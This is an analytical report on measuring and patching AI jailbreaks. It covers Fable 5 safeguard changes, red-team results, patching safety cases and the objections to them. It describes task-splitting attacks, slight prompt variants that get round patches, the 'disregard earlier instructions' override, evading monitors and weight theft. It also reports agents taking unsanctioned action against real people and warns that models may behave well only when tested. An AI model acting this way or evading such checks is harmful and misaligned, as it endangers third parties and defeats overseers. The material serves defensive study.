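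The fuller draft adds the scores to give a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use.

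If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the report would get CJS-0. Officials who believed the bypass opened up Mythos's full abilities would have given it a high score for capability gain. The scale would have shown where Anthropic and the officials disagreed, but they would still have needed evidence to settle it.

The number of reported jailbreaks can fall while their total severity rises. Suppose people report 18 jailbreaks at CJS-1 and two at CJS-2 in one year, then seven at CJS-1 and one at CJS-4 in the next. If a CJS-1 jailbreak counts as 1 and each level is four times as serious as the one below, the count falls from 20 to eight, but total severity rises from 26 to 71.

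Scores can also fall without any patch. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have had a high capability gain, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero. Severity scores could therefore improve over time just because other companies' models had caught up.

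0DIN, a company that collects jailbreaks, tested known ones on three Claude models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The shutdown interrupted the Fable 5 tests, so 11 is a minimum and the real drop may be smaller. The drop also doesn't show how hard it is to find a new jailbreak, because 0DIN tested only known ones. Without severity grades, readers can't tell whether the 11 were more serious than Amazon's jailbreak.

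Anthropic also opened a programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive security reports. It promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock and to take immediate countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks once it has confirmed them.

### Fewer blocks in August and September

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and relaxed the block on 7 August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should stop, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the system switched to a weaker model about 85% less often on biology questions. It still switches for questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

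A classifier that gets better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones can block fewer harmless requests without weakening protection. The number of blocks also falls if a developer simply raises the score at which the classifier blocks, but then more disguised attacks may get through. Anthropic checked that the new biology classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, which suggests that it became more accurate, but it published no attack success rates from before and after the change.

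Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, also came with a policy change. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimates that users of the company's coding tool will see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the hacking safeguards, and also describes this as 60% fewer false positives. But part of the reduction comes from a decision to let the model look for flaws in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards often blocked on purpose. That part doesn't show that the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

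The decision also reversed much of the July patch. Amazon's researchers had used source code, so Anthropic now permits Fable 5.1 to do most of what they got Fable 5 to do. Anyone who repeated their experiment on Fable 5.1 would probably have little to report. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would only make the model worse for defenders, and in July again criticised "trigger-happy guardrails".

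Fable 5.1 still blocks exploit development and the search for flaws in compiled programs, where attackers benefit more. To test these blocks, Anthropic had an AI attacker pursue goals such as deploying ransomware in a sealed-off test system. The attacker could send up to 400 messages, see which ones the safeguards blocked, and go back and try another route. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. This is the best evidence that protection did not weaken as the blocks became less frequent, though Anthropic used its own attacker.

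Outside testers found little that was dangerous. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful answers to two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones. The result for harmful questions is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon.

A third firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours testing and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that one was permitted behaviour. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts that the policy allowed. Four of those ten led to a working exploit, but only because a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well alone, though it reports no test of this. The number of jailbreaks could be counted as 11, four or none, depending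 on the definition.

Anthropic also relaxed its rule of keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* explains that one purpose of the rule was to catch misuse spread over many requests. Eligible business customers can now use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without Anthropic keeping their data while Anthropic finishes a system that stores the data on the customers' own cloud services. Until then, Anthropic can't search those customers' past conversations for jailbreaks, so it may discover fewer of them.

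As of 1 September, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. That doesn't quite rule out a universal jailbreak, because one that takes months of specialist work to find could get a lower severity grade. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5.1 in 74 hours of testing, which suggests only that similar testers would need at least 25 hours on average to find one. Pliny's claim from July remains unconfirmed.

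## The argument that fast patching can keep risk acceptable

A developer can accept that experts will keep finding jailbreaks and still argue that the risk is low. A novice who wants to build a biological weapon probably needs many answers over weeks or months. If jailbreaks are hard to find and the developer notices and closes each one quickly, the novice may never get enough help.

Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, considers an attacker who needs 100 answers and a monitoring system that has only a 5% chance of catching each request. Human reviewers check what the monitor flags, ban the user and call the FBI. The chance of catching the attacker before the hundredth answer is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

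This assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent. If it always catches 5% of attackers and never catches the rest, it still catches 5% of requests, but 95% of attackers finish. Redwood Research acknowledges that the plan fails against someone who can consistently fool the monitors. It proposes running several different monitors and banning people quickly, so that an attacker gets few chances to learn what works.

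Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) applies similar reasoning to Claude Opus 4. The company aims to make universal jailbreaks hard to find, detect the ones people find, and strengthen its classifiers against them "within days to weeks". It considers this fast enough because the experts it consulted thought AI would contribute to such weapons mostly through repeated interactions over a long process. Anthropic does not intend these protections to stop someone from getting a single, commonly available fact.

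### From testers' hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* works out the argument for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Paid testers try to get answers to as many as they can, in any order. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards. The developer then plots, for each tester, how many requests they had fulfilled after a given number of hours. Constant bans would disrupt the test, so the developer leaves the testers' accounts open and adds the time that a separate group needed to get around a ban.

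The developer then converts this effort into risk. Let *Q* be the number of requests a novice would make per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) the extra time it takes to get *r* requests past them. If *p*₀(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t* without safeguards, the chance with safeguards, *p*₁, satisfies

*p*₁(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₀(*r*/*Q*).

The novice reaches the same chance of success, but later. The expected harm per year is the number of attempts per year, times the damage from a success, times the average of *p*₁ over the lengths of time people are willing to spend. Subtracting the harm expected without the AI system gives the harm the system adds.

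For example, suppose 20 people a year make an attempt. With an unrestricted model, anyone who keeps going for 60 days has a 10% chance of success, and anyone who stops earlier has none. If half of the 20 last 60 days, one attempt a year succeeds on average. If safeguards raise the time needed to 120 days and only a tenth of people last that long, the average falls to 0.2. If an average of 0.1 attempts a year would have succeeded without AI, the safeguards reduce the number of successes the system adds from 0.9 a year to 0.1.

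The paper calls its version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The result depends heavily on how long people will keep trying, which experts have to guess.

People may find better jailbreaks after release, so the developer keeps testing. The testers may search forums and buy jailbreaks on black markets. The developer also simulates the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and every attempt under way speeds up as if the safeguards were gone. With the paper's example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who repairs the safeguards or restricts access within one month would keep the risk below it.

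### Testing the patches

The hypothetical developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks. In a test, someone who found a universal jailbreak in the morning could use it on the whole set of requests before the next patch. The paper assumes that a real novice would benefit from at most three answers a day, because other work would take up the rest of the day. During testing, the developer therefore patches after 24 hours or three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first.

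Giving edited copies of each successful jailbreak to other testers, which is called oversampling, makes the result depend less on luck. If testers find only two jailbreaks, 20 copies of each give the developer 40 trials of the patching system instead of two. Each trial shows one way events could have gone after the same discovery, so the developer should average the results and not count them as 40 discoveries. Because the trials all derive from two jailbreaks, they are weak evidence about how patching would handle an unrelated one.

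### How much an attacker gets before the patch

A hypothetical attacker needs 200 answers and gets 20 an hour with a working jailbreak. The times in the table run from the first answer to a patch that fully blocks that jailbreak.

| | Patched after 3 hours | Patched after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the first jailbreak | 60 | 200, after 10 hours |
| Jailbreaks needed for all 200 answers | 4 | 1 |
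| If the attacker needs only one answer | Gets it after 3 minutes | Gets it after 3 minutes |

With the three-hour patch, the attacker has to find three more jailbreaks. That takes 21 hours if each one takes seven hours, the time AISI's expert once needed. But if the attacker can get around each patch with a slight change that takes ten minutes to find, all three take half an hour, and patching quickly achieves little.

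The 24-hour patch fails completely here, though it would work well against the novice in the safety case. At three answers a day, the novice would get only three from each jailbreak and would need 67 jailbreaks. The patch's effect depends on whether attackers can ask their questions in advance and save the answers. An attacker who already knows what to ask could collect everything in a day and use it for months, which isn't possible when the next question depends on today's laboratory result.

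If an attacker needs only one answer to cause harm, neither patch helps, and the developer has to block the request before the model answers it. Redwood Research's 5% monitor would have only a 5% chance of catching an attacker who needs one answer, but a 79% chance of catching one who needs 30. Redwood Research doubts that so few answers would help much with biological weapons, but admits that its argument might depend on this. The safety case paper also says that its argument is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests.

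Slower detection may be acceptable when jailbreaks are used for hacking. Redwood Research suggested that keeping damage below $100 million might only require keeping hacking requests below about 100,000, because AI would mainly lower the cost of work that existing hackers already do. This reasoning would no longer hold for a model that can carry out a serious attack by itself.

### Paying for discovery or for repair

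A developer with a limited budget can look for jailbreaks before attackers find them, or respond faster afterwards. Majumdar and Chavan, whose theorems covered eventual repair, also model this choice as a game. The defender commits to a rate of proactive discovery, *m*, and a rate of repair after a compromise, *μ*. The attacker sees both and decides how hard to search. If the attacker's search finds the flaw at rate *s*, then

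probability of compromise = *s*/(*s* + *m*),

average compromise time = (1/*μ*) × *s*/(*s* + *m*).

The average compromise time includes cases in which the defender finds the flaw first and the compromise lasts zero days. Suppose attacker and defender each need ten days on average to find a flaw, and the attacker finds it first half the time. If repair takes ten days, the average compromise time is five days, and if repair takes one day, it is half a day. The attacker is still first half the time, because repair starts only after one of them has found the flaw.

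Faster repair can also discourage the attacker, who has less time to profit from a success. In the model, the attacker gives up entirely once

*m* × *μ* ≥ *v* × *r*/*c*,

where *v* is the value of a working attack per unit of time, *r* is how fast each unit of effort finds flaws, and *c* is the cost of a unit of effort. Doubling the speed of repair therefore does as much to deter an attacker as doubling the rate of discovery. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples, extra spending on repair alone cuts the probability of compromise from 50% to 36%, purely because the attacker searches less.

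But a defender who can pay for faster repair may spend less on discovery, which cancels this effect. In another example, a defender who can improve only discovery has a 58% probability of compromise and an average compromise time of 0.58 units. A defender who can improve both chooses less discovery and faster repair. The probability is still 58%, but the average time falls to 0.25 units. Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from real attacks.

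The game assumes that the attacker's gain and the defender's loss both grow the longer a compromise lasts. If one answer gives the attacker everything they want, a faster repair neither reduces the damage nor discourages the attempt. The defender in the game also considers only its own loss. With the speed of repair fixed, a company that bears a tenth of the damage would pay for full deterrence only if discovery cost a tenth of the most that a company bearing all the damage would accept.

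### The arms-race objection

Williams-King and colleagues think that defenders who patch one attack after another will keep falling behind if new attacks take far fewer resources than new defences. Bloggers could maintain lists of working jailbreaks, while each defence took researchers substantial effort and often failed to generalise. One simple type of attack, telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions, worked against system prompts on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months.

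Williams-King and colleagues trace the problem to the design of language models, which receive the developer's instructions and the user's text as one stream with no strict boundary between them. Programs written in languages such as C have a similar weakness, since an attacker can sometimes get the computer to treat data as commands. After decades of defensive research, errors in handling memory still account for about 70% of reported software vulnerabilities. They conclude that the lasting remedies are to use a language that prevents such errors or to prove the code correct.

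Defenders of patching can reply that most computer security works by continual repair. People bank and shop with software written in C, even though researchers keep finding flaws in that software. AISI and the NCSC made the same comparison when they supported jailbreak bounties, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Developers of ordinary software often get a head start, however. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 publicly listed vulnerabilities and found that developers had written a fix before publication in 97.1% of cases, by a median of 18 days. The sample included only vulnerabilities with a linked patch, so the true share is probably lower. When a jailbreaker posts a working prompt on social media, the model's developer gets no head start.

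The objection is strongest where new jailbreaks remain easy to find. AISI's testing suggests that developers have made jailbreaking much harder for biological misuse but little harder for many other subjects, so patching may be enough for biological misuse but not for those subjects. The critics also have no finished replacement for patching. They favour AI systems with mathematical guarantees or calculated bounds on the probability of harm, but such guarantees seem to require formalising human intentions, which the critics acknowledge is hard.

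### Cases that patching may not reach

A developer can start patching a jailbreak only after somebody notices it. Suppose a developer detects 80% of the jailbreaks in use and patches each of those within three hours. Its recorded repair time would be excellent, but attackers using the other 20% could collect all 200 answers, and faster patches wouldn't stop them.

Anthropic tries to find such attacks with slower, more accurate monitors that check conversations afterwards, and pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets. An attacker who evades the monitors and tells nobody could go undetected. Checking conversations afterwards also requires storing them, which Anthropic no longer does for some Fable 5 customers.

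Irreversible harm leaves less room to learn from failures. In the example with 20 attempts a year, the safeguarded system still allowed one additional success every ten years. Society might tolerate that rate for fraud schemes but not for epidemics, and a later patch would not undo either. Williams-King and colleagues use NASA to show what a stricter standard costs. Professional software typically has 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines, which would mean at least 6,000 bugs in a 400,000-line program. NASA spent about $30 million a year on a program of that size to reduce the rate to 0.01 per 1,000 lines, or about four bugs in total.

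Patches don't reach copies of a model that other people control. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* points out that once a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), it can no longer monitor users, limit their requests or revoke access. Redwood Research says its plan does nothing for openly released models. Patching a closed model can delay misuse until open models become as capable, but that delay may be getting shorter. In hacking tests, AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

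A developer can at least make theft of a model's weights slow enough to detect. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes limits on outgoing network traffic, which work because the weights are such large files. If the weights took up two terabytes and a thief could send only one megabyte a second unnoticed, the theft would take about 23 days. Later patches can't change a complete copy that has already been stolen.

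Sometimes the model itself causes the failure. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in a routine hacking test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. No user had to find a jailbreak, so how long people are willing to search for one doesn't measure this risk. The safety case paper excludes this problem by assuming that its AI assistant can't cause large-scale harm on its own and behaves in tests as it does in use.

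A developer can still repair such a model or shut it down. But Williams-King and colleagues warn that a model could behave well whenever it detects a test, as some malicious programs do when they detect that an analyst is running them. Passing a retest would then be poor evidence that the repair worked.

### Better evidence than a count of reports

Suppose one developer has 20 public jailbreaks in a year and patches each within three hours, while another has five and takes three days to patch each. An attacker who needs a working jailbreak for ten hours could finish using any of the second developer's five, but not using a single one of the first developer's 20. Four kinds of measurement would show this difference better than the number of public jailbreaks.

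The detection rate is the share of successful attacks that the developer notices. Nobody can calculate it from detected attacks alone, but testers can use working jailbreaks on the live system without warning the monitoring staff and record how many answers they get before anyone reacts. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lists testing the company's monitoring among its aims. Publishing the rate would make the safety argument much easier to check.

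Time to repair should be measured from the first harmful answer until the patch protects every user. Research on ordinary software shows how much the choice of dates matters. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined flaws in servers that connect AI models to outside tools. Repairs took 37.3 days from the first public report, but unrepaired flaws had been public for 92.3 days when the study ended. Averaging only the completed repairs would make the response look faster than it was. Both figures also exclude the time before anyone reported the flaws.

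The success rate of a jailbreak's variants after a repair shows whether the attacker has to start again. *P2Patch* tracked related gaps that official software fixes had left open, and some were still open in August 2026. In one program, developers closed the gap after 13 days but had already published two releases that contained it. Some of these gaps may not be exploitable, and a jailbreak test also has to check whether the gaps it finds can be exploited. *PatchBench* (2026) collects only cases in which a model gave clear, usable help with something harmful, because a vague answer makes it hard to tell whether a patch removed the behaviour. It also checks which nearby behaviours a patch damages.

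Recurrence is the share of repaired jailbreaks that work again on later models. Majumdar and Chavan recommend keeping the full conversation, the versions of the model and its defences, and the rule for judging success. Without that rule, a developer could mistake a change in grading for a repair. Testers should retry both the original prompt and its variants on each new model.
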